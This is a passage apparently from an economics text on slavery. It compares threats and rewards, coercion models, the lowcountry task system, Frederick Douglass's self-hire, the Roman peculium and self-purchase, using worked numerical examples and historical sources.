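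A simpler explanation of Roman rewards might be that owners were kind, feared revolt, or wanted to display their wealth. Dari-Mattiacci replies that the slaves most likely to be rewarded were skilled people with little inclination to revolt, and that an owner who wants to display wealth can give presents to anyone. Owners might have been kind only to some slaves, but then we would need to know why they favoured skilled ones.

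His model also implies that the use of rewards should change as the economy changes. From the third century BC, Rome conquered rich and educated cities around the Mediterranean, which supplied skilled captives just as growing commerce created work for them. By the third century AD, the supply had dried up and the economy was turning back to agriculture, where punishment was enough. This fits the broad outline of Roman history, but much else changed over those six centuries. Scheidel (2005) compares slavery in classical Greece, Roman Italy and elsewhere, and treats incentives as only one of several critical variables, along with the kind of economic activity and the society's values.

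### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative and much simpler than Dari-Mattiacci's model. A slave can work or shirk. Working makes him worse off by 10, in units that let us compare tiredness, pain and money. The owner receives a signal of whether the slave worked, which is right with probability $q$ in either case. If $q$ is 1, the owner always knows the truth, and if $q$ is 0.5, the signal is no more accurate than a coin toss.

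Suppose the owner inflicts a punishment $P$ whenever the signal indicates shirking. A slave who shirks suffers it with probability $q$. A slave who works still suffers it with probability $1-q$. Working is worth the trouble only if it reduces his expected punishment by at least 10:

$$qP-(1-q)P \ge 10 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P \ge \frac{10}{2q-1}$$

An owner who instead pays a reward whenever the signal indicates work needs a reward of the same size, by the same algebra.

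| Chance the signal is right ($q$) | Punishment or reward needed | Expected punishment of a slave who works | Expected reward of a slave who works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 11.25 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The expected reward is exactly 10 more than the expected punishment, however bad the signal is. So if each unit of pain cost the owner one unit of money, he would always choose punishment. Bad information alone doesn't make him offer a reward, because he must also have something to lose by hurting the slave.

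Let each unit of punishment cost the owner $k$ in lost work, doctor's bills or a lower sale price. Rewards are then cheaper when

$$k(1-q) > q$$

With $k=2$, rewards are cheaper than threats whenever $q$ is below two thirds. At $q=0.9$, threats cost the owner 2.5 on average and rewards cost 11.25, so he threatens. At $q=0.6$, threats cost him 40 and rewards cost 30, so he pays. If he has spent years training the slave, $k$ might be as high as 9, and then rewards are cheaper whenever $q$ is below 0.9.

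The choice between threats and rewards matters far more to the slave than to the owner. At $q=0.6$, a slave who works under threats is 30 worse off, because he bears 10 of effort and, on average, 20 of undeserved punishment. Under rewards he is 20 better off. Switching from threats to rewards therefore makes the slave 50 better off and saves the owner 10, but the owner considers only his own saving when he chooses.

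The example puts no ceiling on pain. If 40 were the most that anyone could suffer, no threat would work once $q$ fell below 0.625. It also ignores the owner's option of giving up on the work, which he should take at $q=0.6$ unless the work is worth more than 30 to him. Finally, it assumes he knows that the work costs the slave 10, so the problem of hidden capacity does not arise.

When $q$ is 1, the owner never has to carry out his threat. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2011) makes the same point about standard models of this kind, in which we would observe no punishment if monitoring were perfect. American owners did punish people. Fenoaltea counted 125 page references under "brutality" and "whipping" in the index of *Slave Testimony*, a collection edited by the historian John Blassingame. We would expect frequent whipping if owners often couldn't tell who had worked,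 but also if they whipped slaves for answering back or because they enjoyed it.

### Workers with nowhere else to go

So far the slave has only been able to work or shirk. If he could also run away, he would compare the owner's treatment with what he expected to find elsewhere, which economists call his *outside option*. In the worked example, threats at $q=0.6$ leave a working slave 30 worse off. If running away would leave him only 25 worse off, allowing for the danger of capture, the threats will cause him to run away.

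Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, models this point and concludes that pain is inflicted on people with bad alternatives. He uses the model to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child labourers but not adults. Most children, unlike adults, couldn't go and work for somebody else.

The economist Chris Blattman applied a similar idea to American slavery. In 2014 a reviewer in *The Economist* suggested that slaves might have picked more cotton partly because their owners treated them better. Blattman (2014) objected that the reviewer had ignored the economic literature on coercion, which finds that violence and pain work better where people have very poor options. On this view, coercion could explain rising output on cotton plantations without better treatment, because slaves had almost nowhere to go.

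Chwe takes the outside option as given. Acemoglu and Wolitzky let the employer make it worse, and they regard this as the essence of coercion. They call the means of doing so "guns", which covers armed guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes refusal more painful. A worker who turns down the employer's terms suffers $g$ and then escapes to an outside option worth $\bar u$. If he accepts, he chooses an effort level $a$, which is also the probability that the work succeeds, at a personal cost $c(a)$. The employer can pay a wage $w$ or inflict a punishment $p$ after success ($h$) or failure ($l$). The worker will accept only if

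$$a(w^h-p^h)+(1-a)(w^l-p^l)-c(a) \ge \bar u-g$$

The left side is what the worker expects from staying, and the right side is what he expects from leaving. He has no money, so the employer can't fine him. The employer's best contract is to pay the worker only after success and punish him only after failure.

More guns make the right side smaller, so each extra unit of $g$ lets the employer cut the wage after success by one unit. But he saves that unit only when the work succeeds. If it succeeds half the time, he saves 0.5 on average, and if it succeeds nine times in ten, he saves 0.9. Coercion is therefore more valuable to an employer who wants a lot of effort. Economists call coercion and effort *complements*, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other.

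In this model, an employer uses less force on workers who have somewhere better to go, though we might expect him to use more. Such workers are more expensive to satisfy, so he settles for less effort from them. He then pays out rewards less often, so force saves him less.

This helps explain why a shortage of workers has sometimes weakened coercion and sometimes strengthened it. A shortage raises the price of what workers produce, which makes their effort worth more to a coercive employer. It also raises the wages they could get elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the second effect was stronger in Western Europe after the Black Death, when serfs could leave for the towns. In Eastern Europe, where towns were fewer and weaker and Western demand for farm goods was strong, landlords tightened serfdom as the population fell.

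The model also bears on whether slavery was efficient. Coercion raises effort, as Fogel and Engerman thought. But the worker loses the whole of $g$, while the employer gains only $g$ times the chance of success and must also pay for the guns. With $g=10$ and an 80% chance of success, the worker loses 10 and the employer gains at most 8. Coercion therefore always lowers their combined welfare. In Chwe's model, coercion usually raises efficiency instead, because the worker gets at least the value of his outside option whatever happens, and the employer can't reduce that value. For forced slavery, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's assumption seems much closer to the facts.

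Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer, who has less reason to use force. In their model, a slave market makes people who are already enslaved worse off on average, because it moves them towards the owners who can get the most out of them. A coerced worker's pay is a poor guide to how well they live, because a productive employer may use more force and also pay more after success. This matters for Fogel and Engerman's finding that slaves' incomes were close to those of comparable free workers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that finding has nothing to do with efficiency.

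Acemoglu and Wolitzky mostly assume that punishing a worker costs the employer nothing, whereas Dari-Mattiacci's argument depends on punishment being expensive. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that their main results survive costly punishment if each additional unit of punishment costs less than the one before. The additional cost probably rises when an owner goes from beating a skilled slave to maiming him, so the two models may be hard to combine.

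### Skills that only one owner can use

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, force also affects what a slave wants to learn. Suppose that learning the quirks of his owner's sugar mill would make him more productive there and nowhere else. If he learned them, his owner would use more force to get more effort from him, and he would be worse off. He therefore has a reason to stay ignorant of the mill, and even to sabotage it.

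A slave has the opposite incentive with a skill he could use after escaping. If he learned carpentry, he might be able to support himself in a town. This would improve his outside option more than it improved his value to his owner, so his owner would coerce him less. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that coerced workers will learn too little of what is useful only to their present owner and too much of what is useful elsewhere, compared with uncoerced workers.

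Coercion lets a slave owner keep more of the gain from skills that are useful only to him, so he has more reason to teach those skills than an ordinary employer has. His slaves could easily be careful not to learn much even though he is eager to train them.

This gives another explanation of Fenoaltea's pattern. If careful jobs are the ones where a worker must learn a lot about a particular employer's business, coercion will work badly in them even if fear doesn't affect concentration. Acemoglu and Wolitzky defend the link by noting that Fenoaltea often describes careful work as skilled work. But many careful skills are useful to more than one employer. A good vinedresser can prune anyone's vines, so their explanation seems to fit mill work better than vineyard work.

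### What better information would change

We can't tell from the historical pattern which explanation is right, because careful work is usually also hard to judge. Rihll (2021), in *Slavery and Technology in Pre-Industrial Contexts*, finds that Greek and Roman slaves in manufacturing and services did skilled or careful work and responded to rewards more than to punishment. Both Fenoaltea and Dari-Mattiacci would expect that. A better test would be a job that needs a steady hand but where every mistake shows immediately, such as copying a text that the owner can check against the original. Dari-Mattiacci's model favours threats for such a copyist, while Fenoaltea's favours rewards.

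Their disagreement matters most when the owner gets better at seeing what the slave does. In the worked example with $k=2$, raising $q$ from 0.6 to 1 cuts the cost of threats from 40 to 0 and the cost of rewards from 30 to 10. An owner who had been paying rewards would switch to threats. Dari-Mattiacci draws this conclusion himself, writing that the limit on punishment is "mobile" and depends on the master's monitoring technology.

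Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a problem with learning that also depends on effort being hidden. If an employer could dictate how hard people worked, the force he used would not depend on the value of their output. A slave who learned the quirks of the mill would then bring no extra force on himself, though he would gain nothing from learning them either.

Better information weakens Fenoaltea's argument much less. It might calm a slave somewhat, since he would no longer have to fear a beating for something he hadn't done. But a threat works only if it frightens people, and if frightened people prune badly, they will still do so when the owner can see every cut.

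## Task work and self-hire

An owner who can't see how hard a slave works can stop trying to judge it. He can claim a fixed amount of work or money and leave the slave whatever remains. The task system and self-hire both worked this way. If a slave can produce $Y$ and the owner claims $F$, the slave's residual is

$$R = Y - F$$

The owner only has to check that he has received $F$, and the slave has a reason to work hard because he or she keeps the remainder, $R$. On a rice plantation, $F$ might be half an acre of hoed ground and $R$ the rest of the afternoon. For a slave who found his own work in a city, $F$ was a regular payment and $R$ was the rest of his earnings.

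Under this arrangement, the slave bears all the losses from bad luck, because he owes $F$ even when $Y$ is small. The owner also has to choose $F$ without knowing what the slave can produce. If the owner watches him to find out, the slave has a reason to work slowly.

### A day on a Georgia rice plantation

Olmsted visited a Georgia rice plantation in the 1850s, and the online archive Documenting the American South reproduces his account. He calls the owner Mr. X. *Work and Culture* (Morgan 1982), a history of the task system, identifies the owner as Richard J. Arnold of Bryan County.

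Embankments divided Arnold's rice land into fields of about twenty acres, and open ditches divided each field into quarter-acre plots. Before a gang started on a field, the driver, who was also a slave, staked out the day's tasks with a five-foot measuring rod. With a boy to set the stakes, he could lay out forty acres a day in half-acre tasks.

Arnold rated his field hands by physical capacity. Children began as quarter hands and rose to half hands, three-quarter hands and finally full hands, though some people of weak build never reached the top grade. They moved back down as they aged or fell ill. A three-quarter hand did three quarters of a full hand's task, and the lighter grades did proportionately less. Olmsted lists the daily tasks of a full hand:

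| Work | Daily task |
|---|---|
| Digging drains in light meadow land | 1,000 cubic feet |
| Ditching in swamp with few stumps | 500 cubic feet |
| Ditching in heavy cypress swamp | 200 cubic feet |
| Hoeing rice | half to two thirds of an acre |
| Sowing rice | 2 acres |
| Reaping rice | three quarters of an acre |
| Threshing | 500 to 600 sheaves |
| Splitting rails | 100 rails |

The ditching task varied fivefold with the ground. Anyone could see whether a swamp was full of cypress, so Arnold could adjust the task for it without relying on what a ditcher said about his own strength.

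Work began at sunrise, and the hands ate breakfast in the field at about eight. Most didn't stop for dinner until they had finished. Olmsted saw one or two people leave soon after one o'clock and several more at about two. Between three and four he met a dozen women and several men walking home.

People who can leave when they finish have a reason to hoe badly. The driver therefore walked among them, calling on them to strike harder or hoe deeper, and sent people back to redo whatever they had done poorly, so that careless work took more time than it saved. He had to stay in the field until the tasks were done, so he had no reason to make them too large for the owner's benefit. If he had misjudged the difficulty of the ground, he could excuse people from finishing, but he couldn't add to their tasks. Arnold had given up control over pace and over the hours left at the end of the day, but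 he still paid for somebody to check the quality of the work.

On the day of Olmsted's visit, some women were burning stubble without tasks. Recent rain had made some plots harder to burn than others, so equal plots no longer meant equal work. Arnold had to supervise the women's time instead of their output, and they worked by the day under a driver. When he inspected the ground, he complained that they had burned no more than a quarter of what they usually did in task work. Wet stubble accounts for some of the difference, so shirking can't explain all of it.

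### Why everyone got the same quota

Arnold could have matched each person's quota to his or her ability. Barzel argues that owners avoided this because slaves would have responded by hiding their ability. This is called the ratchet problem.

Suppose a woman can hoe a tenth of an acre an hour and can work at most ten hours a day. With a fixed task of half an acre, she finishes in five hours and has the other five to herself. Now suppose that when anyone regularly finishes more than an hour early, her owner doubles that person's task from the next season onwards. If she works at her true speed, she gets five free hours a day in the first season and none after that. If she takes nine hours over the half-acre, she gets one free hour a day for as long as she stays. Hiding her speed gives her more free time in total if she expects to stay for more than five seasons. Hoeing slowly is also less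 tiring, which gives her another reason to hide her speed.

The owner gets half an acre a day from the slave whether she hides her speed or has a fixed task. He gains nothing by threatening to raise her quota, and she loses four hours a day. If the quota depends on custom rather than her own performance, she can work as fast as she likes.

The historical record mostly supports Barzel on this point. According to Morgan's table of tasks, lowcountry planters expected a slave to split 100 rails a day in the 1750s and between 100 and 125 a century later. Some quotas did rise. In places, the rice task went from a quarter acre to half an acre after planters moved from inland swamps to tidal ones, where they could flood the fields to kill weeds. That increase followed a change in the work, and it applied to fast and slow workers alike.

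Former slaves also described working at a speed that would have been foolish if owners had raised quotas in response. Scipio King, a former field hand, recalled that he could sometimes do two tasks in a day and take the next day off, and that he could do three in some kinds of work. His owner could easily have learned that he could do twice the standard amount, but King evidently didn't expect his quota to be raised because of it.

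The grading of hands is harder to fit into this account. Arnold asked whether Little Sam was still working with the three-quarter hands, and ordered the driver to put him with the full hands, which raised his daily task by a third. But the reasons Arnold gave were that Sam was twenty, strong and stout. He didn't mention how early Sam finished. Age and build are hard to fake, so an owner could use them to adjust quotas without giving people a reason to work slowly.

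A uniform quota was cruel to people who could not meet it. In the invented example, a woman who can hoe only a twenty-fifth of an acre an hour needs twelve and a half hours to finish half an acre. If the owner excuses her, stronger people have a reason to pretend to be weak. Barzel infers that an owner who cared only about wealth might drive a weak slave to exhaustion "in a vain attempt to meet the quota", as a warning to the others, and that some slaves would die of it. He argues that an owner would not run a machine to destruction this way because machines can't pretend to be weak.

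The abolitionist Theodore Weld published testimony in 1839 that describes this cost. In the passage reprinted in Sage American History's *First Hand Views of Slavery*, a few of the strongest slaves sometimes finished before sunset, while others worked until eight or nine in the evening, and anyone who failed to finish was flogged. On Arnold's plantation, by contrast, a few hands completed any unfinished tasks the next day while the rest of the gang moved on. Weld was campaigning against slavery and Olmsted was an owner's guest, so each probably saw or chose to report different things. Both describe finishing times that varied widely, as they would if people of different strength had the same quota.

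The evidence for deaths is weaker. Barzel quotes Stampp's statement that masters on large plantations drove slaves at a pace that was bound to injure their health eventually. But Stampp was writing about large plantations in general, and most of those used gangs. Barzel also expects that owners who set uniform quotas wanted slaves of similar ability. He cites Olmsted's description of tall, sinewy young men on plantations along the Mississippi, but a planter would have wanted strong young men under any system.

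### What slaves did with the rest of the day

Slaves used much of their remaining time to grow food and raise animals. Each family on Arnold's plantation had a half-acre garden, and Arnold's household bought all its poultry and eggs from his slaves. Former slaves from elsewhere, quoted by Morgan, commonly remembered plots of four or five acres, and some remembered more than ten. One man, John Bacon, sold a small crop and bought chickens. He then paid $10 for a sow, raised and sold hogs until he could buy a mare, and bred a horse from her.

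We know about Bacon because Union soldiers took the horse and, after the Civil War, the federal Southern Claims Commission compensated southerners who had remained loyal to the Union for property its army had taken. The commission allowed claims by 89 former slaves from Liberty County, Georgia, 50 of whom had been field hands. The claims averaged $357.43 and ranged from $49 to $2,290. Nearly all the claimants had lost hogs, and most had also lost corn, rice and fowls. Paris James, a former driver, claimed a horse, eight cows, sixteen sheep, twenty-six hogs and a wagon.

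These 89 people had owned enough to make a claim worthwhile and had persuaded the commission, so their average is far above what a typical slave owned. They also had a reason to exaggerate. The commissioners doubted another driver's claim to twenty cows, although two white and three black witnesses supported him. Plantation records give some independent support. On one South Carolina plantation in 1859, almost forty slaves, more than half of the adult men, owned at least one head of cattle. Most former slaves who estimated horse ownership said that 15 to 20% of the slaves on a plantation owned a horse.

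Very little of this property had legal protection. In 1714 the South Carolina legislature forbade slaves to plant corn, peas or rice for themselves, or to keep hogs, cattle or horses. Legislators were still complaining in 1740 that owners let slaves breed horses. By 1751 they had narrowed the ban to stop slaves from selling rice and corn to anyone except their own masters. In Barzel's terms, slaves had economic rights to crops and animals long before the law recognized those rights even to this extent.

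The arrangement benefited owners in ways besides faster hoeing. They could escape the malarial coast in summer, and they could buy provisions from people who had few other legal customers. Henry Laurens, a wealthy South Carolina planter, told an overseer to buy slaves' provisions "at the lowest price that they will sell it for". (Slaves could sometimes do better by trading illegally with neighbours and boatmen.) Owning property also made slaves less likely to run away. Rufus King, another planter, wrote that no slave with a full poultry house and a half-finished canoe would ever leave. A slave's pigs were in effect a bond, forfeited on escape, so giving slaves time of their own made it easier for the owner to control where they were.

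Owners usually kept providing food and clothing regardless of how much slaves produced for themselves. July Roberts, a former slave, said that "every week we drew our rations no matter what we raised". An owner who cut rations as gardens improved would have taxed the extra work, just as raising the quota would have.

Slaves needed their free afternoons to look after homes and families as well as gardens, according to a history of inland rice fields by Charleston County. *All the time is work time* (Pruneau 1997) examines how men and women experienced the task system differently, which a count of finished plots doesn't show.

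Barzel's account considers only an owner and a slave, so it misses part of how slaves' property worked. Nancy Bacon inherited cattle from her husband, who had belonged to a different owner. Her cousin drove them from that owner's plantation to the one where she lived, and the owner did not object. Diana Cummings's master didn't let her sell anything, so she sold her crops and animals through her husband, whose master allowed him to sell. Slaves recognised one another's claims to animals and had rules about who inherited them. Owners tolerated these rules, but slaves did most of the enforcing.

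### Where the task system came from

The first rice planters in South Carolina already knew about gang labor because many had come from Barbados, where sugar planters used it. Historians have offered several reasons why rice planters used task work instead.

Ulrich Phillips, an early historian of the plantations, attributed the task system to absentee owners, who left the coast in summer to avoid malaria and needed a routine that would run without them. Morgan objects that many sugar planters in the West Indies were also absent from an early date, yet they kept their gangs. Absence probably made task work more attractive to owners who could use it, but it doesn't explain which owners could use it.

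A second theory attributes task work to Africans who already knew how to grow rice. Their expertise might have let them work without direction and bargain for a shorter day. Morgan finds this theory attractive but doubts it. Of the slaves brought to South Carolina before 1740 whose region of origin he could identify, only 15% came from rice-growing areas, and he found no record of lowcountry planters valuing such knowledge. Growing rice also differs from managing irrigated fields. Planters might well have used skills they didn't record, so the lack of records is weaker evidence against the theory than the 15% figure.

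Morgan thinks the crop mattered most. Rice was hardy and needed a few fairly simple operations, whereas tobacco needed scrupulous care at every stage. The drainage ditches that rice required also divided the land into plots that anyone could measure. Slaves in the British West Indies worked by task in coffee and pimento, which needed little supervision and could be weighed by the basket. In one account of a Jamaican coffee plantation, drying the berries was the only job without a task, because it needed constant attention. This fits Barzel's argument well, since owners conceded time to slaves where output was easy to check and watching them all day would have added little.

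But planters on the Sea Islands, along the same coast, later extended tasks to cotton, which needed close attention during hoeing and thinning. One Georgia planter warned in 1796 that using tasks for cotton couldn't work. By the early nineteenth century there was a standard task for every stage of the crop. Most planters further inland grew cotton with gangs from the start. Sea Island cotton was a different variety, but Morgan considers both varieties ideal for gang labour, so the plant's needs can't explain the difference. Coastal planters had already organised their plantations around tasks and were making a great deal of money. By one estimate, a late colonial rice plantation with forty slaves returned 25% a year. With such profits, they had little reason to find out whether gangs would pay even better.

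Slaves also defended the task system. In 1767 a group took a dispute with their driver to their master in Charleston, saying their tasks were harder than other people's. He agreed that tasks could differ greatly and was sorry that one of the group, an "honest, inoffensive fellow," had spent two days on one task. In December 1773 three men ran away from another plantation after being beaten for not finishing their threshing in time. When the South Carolina planter James Henry Hammond tried to replace task work with gang labor, his slaves resisted, and he seems to have failed.

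By the 1820s custom had largely settled the size of tasks. One South Carolinian wrote in 1822 that a planter who increased them would face his neighbours' reproach and make his slaves so discontented that they would be "of but little use to him". He was defending slavery and had reason to make custom sound strong, but Olmsted, who opposed slavery, heard much the same, including that slaves might flee to the swamps if an owner systematically raised tasks. Olmsted also met a man who boasted of making his slaves do double the customary tasks. An owner who broke custom risked these consequences, but the law did not stop him.

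The ratchet problem was that each owner was tempted to promise a fixed quota and then raise it once he knew how fast people could work. A custom shared by a whole district made the promise more believable. Barzel doesn't explain how the customary level arose, but the disputes suggest that slaves helped to set it. *Geography of Time and Labor in the Late Antebellum American Rural South* similarly argues that staple crops strongly influenced how owners organised labour but that people also negotiated working time. It treats gangs and tasks as two ends of a continuum, which fits Arnold's plantation, where people with individual tasks still worked in groups under a driver.

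After emancipation, freed people across the cotton South rejected gang labour, but those in the lowcountry asked to keep working by the task. Many worked two days a week for a landowner in return for a house and about six acres, and had the other days for themselves. When a federal official tried to get freedmen on one Georgia plantation to work by the day, one asked what use freedom was if he had to work harder than before. Morgan prefers to call the task system a way of life rather than an incentive scheme. It could easily have been both, since an owner may adopt an arrangement because it is profitable and the workers may then value it for other reasons.

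### Frederick Douglass and Hugh Auld

Frederick Douglass, later the most famous black abolitionist in the United States, was a slave in Baltimore in the 1830s. His legal owner, Thomas Auld, had left him with Thomas's brother Hugh, a shipyard foreman. Douglass learned to caulk ships and could soon earn $1.50 a day, the highest wage for the trade. He recalled bringing Hugh six or seven dollars in a typical week and sometimes nine.

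In *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave*, Douglass writes that Hugh would count the money and ask, "Is this all?" Hugh could learn the daily wage from anyone in the shipyards, but he couldn't easily know how many days' work Douglass might have found if he had tried harder. When Douglass brought him six dollars, Hugh sometimes gave him six cents back to encourage him. Douglass felt worse for it, because he took any payment as an admission that he was entitled to the whole. Economic models of reward generally assume that a small payment motivates people a little, and don't account for the possibility that it insults them.

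In the spring of 1838 Douglass asked Thomas Auld to let him hire his own time. Thomas refused, saying it was a scheme to escape. About two months later Douglass asked Hugh, who thought about it and agreed. Douglass could find his own employers and make his own contracts. In return he had to pay Hugh $3 every Saturday, whether or not he found work, and provide his own board, clothing and tools. Board cost $2.50 a week. With clothing and tools, he needed about $6 a week to break even.

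The table compares this arrangement with the old one at $1.50 a day. It assumes that Hugh had been spending $3 a week on Douglass's keep and tools, as Douglass later did himself.

| Days of work | Wages | Hugh nets by taking the wages | Hugh nets from self-hire | Douglass keeps from self-hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$3 | $3 | −$6 |
| 2 | $3 | $0 | $3 | −$3 |
| 4 | $6 | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| 6 | $9 | $6 | $3 | $3 |

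Douglass had typically been bringing home six or seven dollars a week, of which Hugh netted three or four under the old arrangement. On these assumptions, Hugh gave up at most about a dollar a week in exchange for a guaranteed income and no longer having to look after Douglass. Douglass took on all the risk of bad weather and slack trade. He thought the new arrangement a hard bargain that gave his master "all the benefits of slaveholding without its evils", but he accepted it as a step towards freedom. He worked nights as well as days and saved a little every week.

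Hugh had given Douglass control over his time, his choice of employer and the effort he put into finding work. Hugh didn't need to check the caulking, because the shipyards that paid for it would. But it was now much harder for him to know where Douglass was and what he intended, and this ended the arrangement in August. One Saturday Douglass left for a religious camp meeting about ten miles from the city without first paying his $3, and he stayed a day longer than he had planned. He went to pay as soon as he returned. Hugh was furious that he had left Baltimore without permission, and told Douglass he could no longer hire his own time, because next he would run away.

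Hugh's anger was a reasonable response to the risk of escape, although it might also look like Smith's love of domineering, because Hugh had lost no money. If the Aulds could have sold Douglass for \$900 (an invented price), an extra one-in-300 chance each week that he would escape would have cost them \$3 a week, as much as he was paying. The Saturday payment had shown Hugh every week that Douglass was still in Baltimore. The risk may also explain why the brothers had given different answers. Thomas owned Douglass and stood to lose his full price, while Hugh collected the weekly income. Barzel usually writes as though one owner weighed all the costs and benefits of a concession, but here they fell on two people.

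Douglass retaliated by doing no work for a week. When Hugh demanded the week's wages on Saturday, Douglass had none to give him, and the two men nearly came to blows. Hugh had taken back the legal control he had conceded, but it earned him nothing until Douglass decided to work again. Douglass then brought home eight or nine dollars a week so that Hugh would not suspect he was planning to escape. Hugh was so pleased that he once gave him 25 cents. On 3 September Douglass escaped to New York.

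Barzel uses self-hire as evidence that owners and slaves both gained from less policing, and quotes Stampp's remark that most slaves eagerly accepted it. Douglass was eager too, but partly because he wanted money to escape. Self-hire made him more productive but also improved his chance of escaping, which helps explain why an owner might refuse it even when it would increase the owner's income.

### Earning slaves in Brazil and the Roman peculium

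Self-hire was far more common in Brazilian cities such as Salvador and Rio de Janeiro. *Escravos de ganho*, or earning slaves, carried goods and passengers, sold food in the street or practised a trade. They paid their owners a fixed sum each day or week and kept the rest of their earnings, from which many had to feed and house themselves. Some owners of modest means lived on the payments from one or two slaves.

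Owners who let slaves hire themselves out gave up control over their time, movements and choice of customers. The slave's takings were hard to observe. Hugh Auld could find out a caulker's daily wage, but the owner of a street seller would have had to follow her around the city and count what dozens of strangers paid her. A fixed fee made this unnecessary, but it also gave her a reason to hide a good week, since her owner might raise the fee if he heard about it. She had no district-wide custom to protect her, like the standard quarter-acre task in the lowcountry.

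Fenoaltea argued that owners used pain for work that needed effort and rewards for work that needed care. Carrying heavy loads takes mostly effort, so he would expect porters to work under overseers and whips. But porters worked all over the city for many customers, and an overseer to follow each porter would have cost a large part of what the porter earned. The difficulty of watching porters seems to explain self-hire better than the effect of fear on concentration does.

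Brazilian cities openly accepted self-hire, while many southern states banned it. The difficulty of watching slaves doesn't explain the difference, since a porter was as hard to follow through Charleston as through Salvador. Southern owners often ignored the bans, which suggests that self-hire was profitable there too, but legislators worried about slaves who moved around unsupervised. Politics also affected the terms of self-hire in Brazil. In 1857 enslaved and freed African porters in Salvador stopped work for more than a week after the city ordered them to register and wear metal tags. An explanation based only on a bargain between one owner and one slave would leave out conflicts like this.

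In Rome, masters let some slaves run businesses, such as shops or moneylending, with a *peculium*. This was a fund of money, goods or other slaves that the slave managed but the master owned. People who did business with the slave could sue the master over unpaid debts, but generally only up to the value of the fund. The master could therefore leave daily decisions to the slave without risking the rest of his wealth, and outsiders had some reason to extend credit to the slave.

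The master had left commercial decisions to the slave. He could count what was in the fund, but it was hard for him to tell whether a loss came from bad luck, laziness or theft, as with the shopkeeper in Dari-Mattiacci's theory. The peculium fits the formula for $R$ less neatly than task work or self-hire does. A master might demand a fixed payment, but he could also take a share or leave the profits to accumulate, and the whole fund belonged to him in law.

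Barzel has another explanation for why Greek and Roman slaves held property. He thinks many had been enslaved for failing to repay loans, and got better terms than captives because they had owed less than everything they could produce. He concedes that his source, the historian William Westermann, seldom separates the two groups. The explanation looks doubtful for Rome, because the city had largely abolished debt bondage for citizens by the end of the fourth century BC. Most Roman slaves after that were captives, foreigners bought from traders, or the children of slaves. The kind of work slaves did is a better guide to which of them received a peculium.

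A master could take the fund back whenever he liked, and the slave could not sue him for it. The cost of supervision explains why a master would let a slave manage the fund, but not why slaves spent years building up wealth that legally belonged to someone else.

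## Self-purchase and the security of what the owner conceded

A slave who saved to buy freedom took the same risk as a Roman slave who built up a peculium. The owner could legally take the savings at any time, or accept the full price and still keep the slave. But slaves mostly earned the money through extra work, and few would have done that work without some hope of being freed. If an owner always took the money, his slaves would soon have stopped earning it.

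### Why an owner would sell freedom

Seventeen years before Barzel's article, Moes (1960), in *The Economics of Slavery in the Ante Bellum South*, argued that owners could profit by letting slaves buy themselves. He was replying to the economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer, who thought that economic forces often worked to keep slavery going. Moes thought they had left out self-purchase, which he considered the owner's best alternative. He reasoned that a slave working toward his freedom would produce more than another planter could force out of him, and could pay from that output, so he could usually outbid everyone else. Moes put this down to the slave's "sentimental attachment to his person".

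Moes compared slaves who hope for freedom with slaves who don't, not with free workers. A slave saving for freedom may work harder than he ever will again, so his owner can gain even if the slave would produce less once free.

The hypothetical slave from the earlier example yields his owner \$70 a year for twenty years, so he is worth \$687 at 8% interest. The owner offers him freedom at that price. If the slave earns and saves an extra \$69 a year, he can pay after ten years, while the owner still collects \$70 a year. The owner then receives \$687 for the remaining ten years of forced labour, which are worth about \$470. The slave may still accept, because nobody else can sell him his freedom. Moes noted that this monopoly allowed an owner to charge more than the market price.

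The economist Ronald Findlay built a formal model of this choice in *Slavery, Incentives, and Manumission* (1975). His owner can get more work by supervising a slave or by paying him, and the slave can save the payments until he has enough to buy himself. If he saves $s$ a year at interest rate $r$, he can pay a price $P$ after $T$ years, where

$$s\,\frac{(1+r)^T-1}{r}=P$$

In the example, 8% interest on the savings would cut the wait from ten years to under eight, though few slaves could lend money safely. Paying the slave more leads him to work more but also lets him buy his freedom sooner, so the owner has to balance the two.

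Barzel used how quickly slaves paid for their freedom as evidence that control was costly. If owners had been getting everything a slave could produce, the slave would have needed the rest of his working life to pay. Some did take two decades or more, but some skilled slaves paid within ten years, so their owners had probably been getting much less than these slaves could produce. In a footnote, Barzel predicted that slaves suited to jobs with pleasant conditions would be more likely to buy themselves, because they took much of their reward in comfort and, once free, would give up some of it for money.

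Moes collected cases from southern industry. One tobacco manufacturer said that almost every slave in his plant made at least \$5 a month for himself, and that some made up to \$28. Emanuel Quivers, a foreman at the Tredegar Iron Works in Richmond, was paid \$1.25 a day and bought himself, his wife and their four children within four years. Another slave's owner let him go to California to mine gold, and he soon sent back \$1,500 for his freedom.

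Moes's most striking case, that of the Louisiana planter and philanthropist John McDonogh, is unreliable. McDonogh wrote that he had let his slaves buy their time bit by bit, starting with Saturday afternoons, and that in sixteen years they had earned him enough to buy twice as many people. According to Cole's *Capitalism and Freedom*, a study of manumission in Louisiana, Fenoaltea investigated the story and found it apocryphal. Other owners did run broadly similar schemes. By 1860, 560 slaveholders had sent about 6,000 people to Liberia through the American Colonization Society, and Burin's *Slave Manumissions* finds that these owners devised lengthy manumission programmes that they expected to serve their own interests as well.

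The man in Olmsted's story, whose executor sold him his freedom for about \$400, shows how far an owner's income could fall below expectations. The estate lost \$27 on him in the bad year. At 8%, the expected earnings of \$150 a year for twenty years would have been worth about \$1,470. The executor accepted a little over a quarter of that and still did well, because the estate had been losing money on the man. A slave trader might have paid more, but a buyer would probably have asked about the doctor's bills and might have offered less because of them.

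### Slaves who lowered their own price

The man may also have been idle on purpose. Barzel notes that a slave who hoped to buy his freedom had a reason to lower his own value, and that some risked insubordination or faked illness to do so. The archdeacon of Barbados opposed self-purchase partly for this reason, warning that a slave would "lessen his value by willful misconduct".

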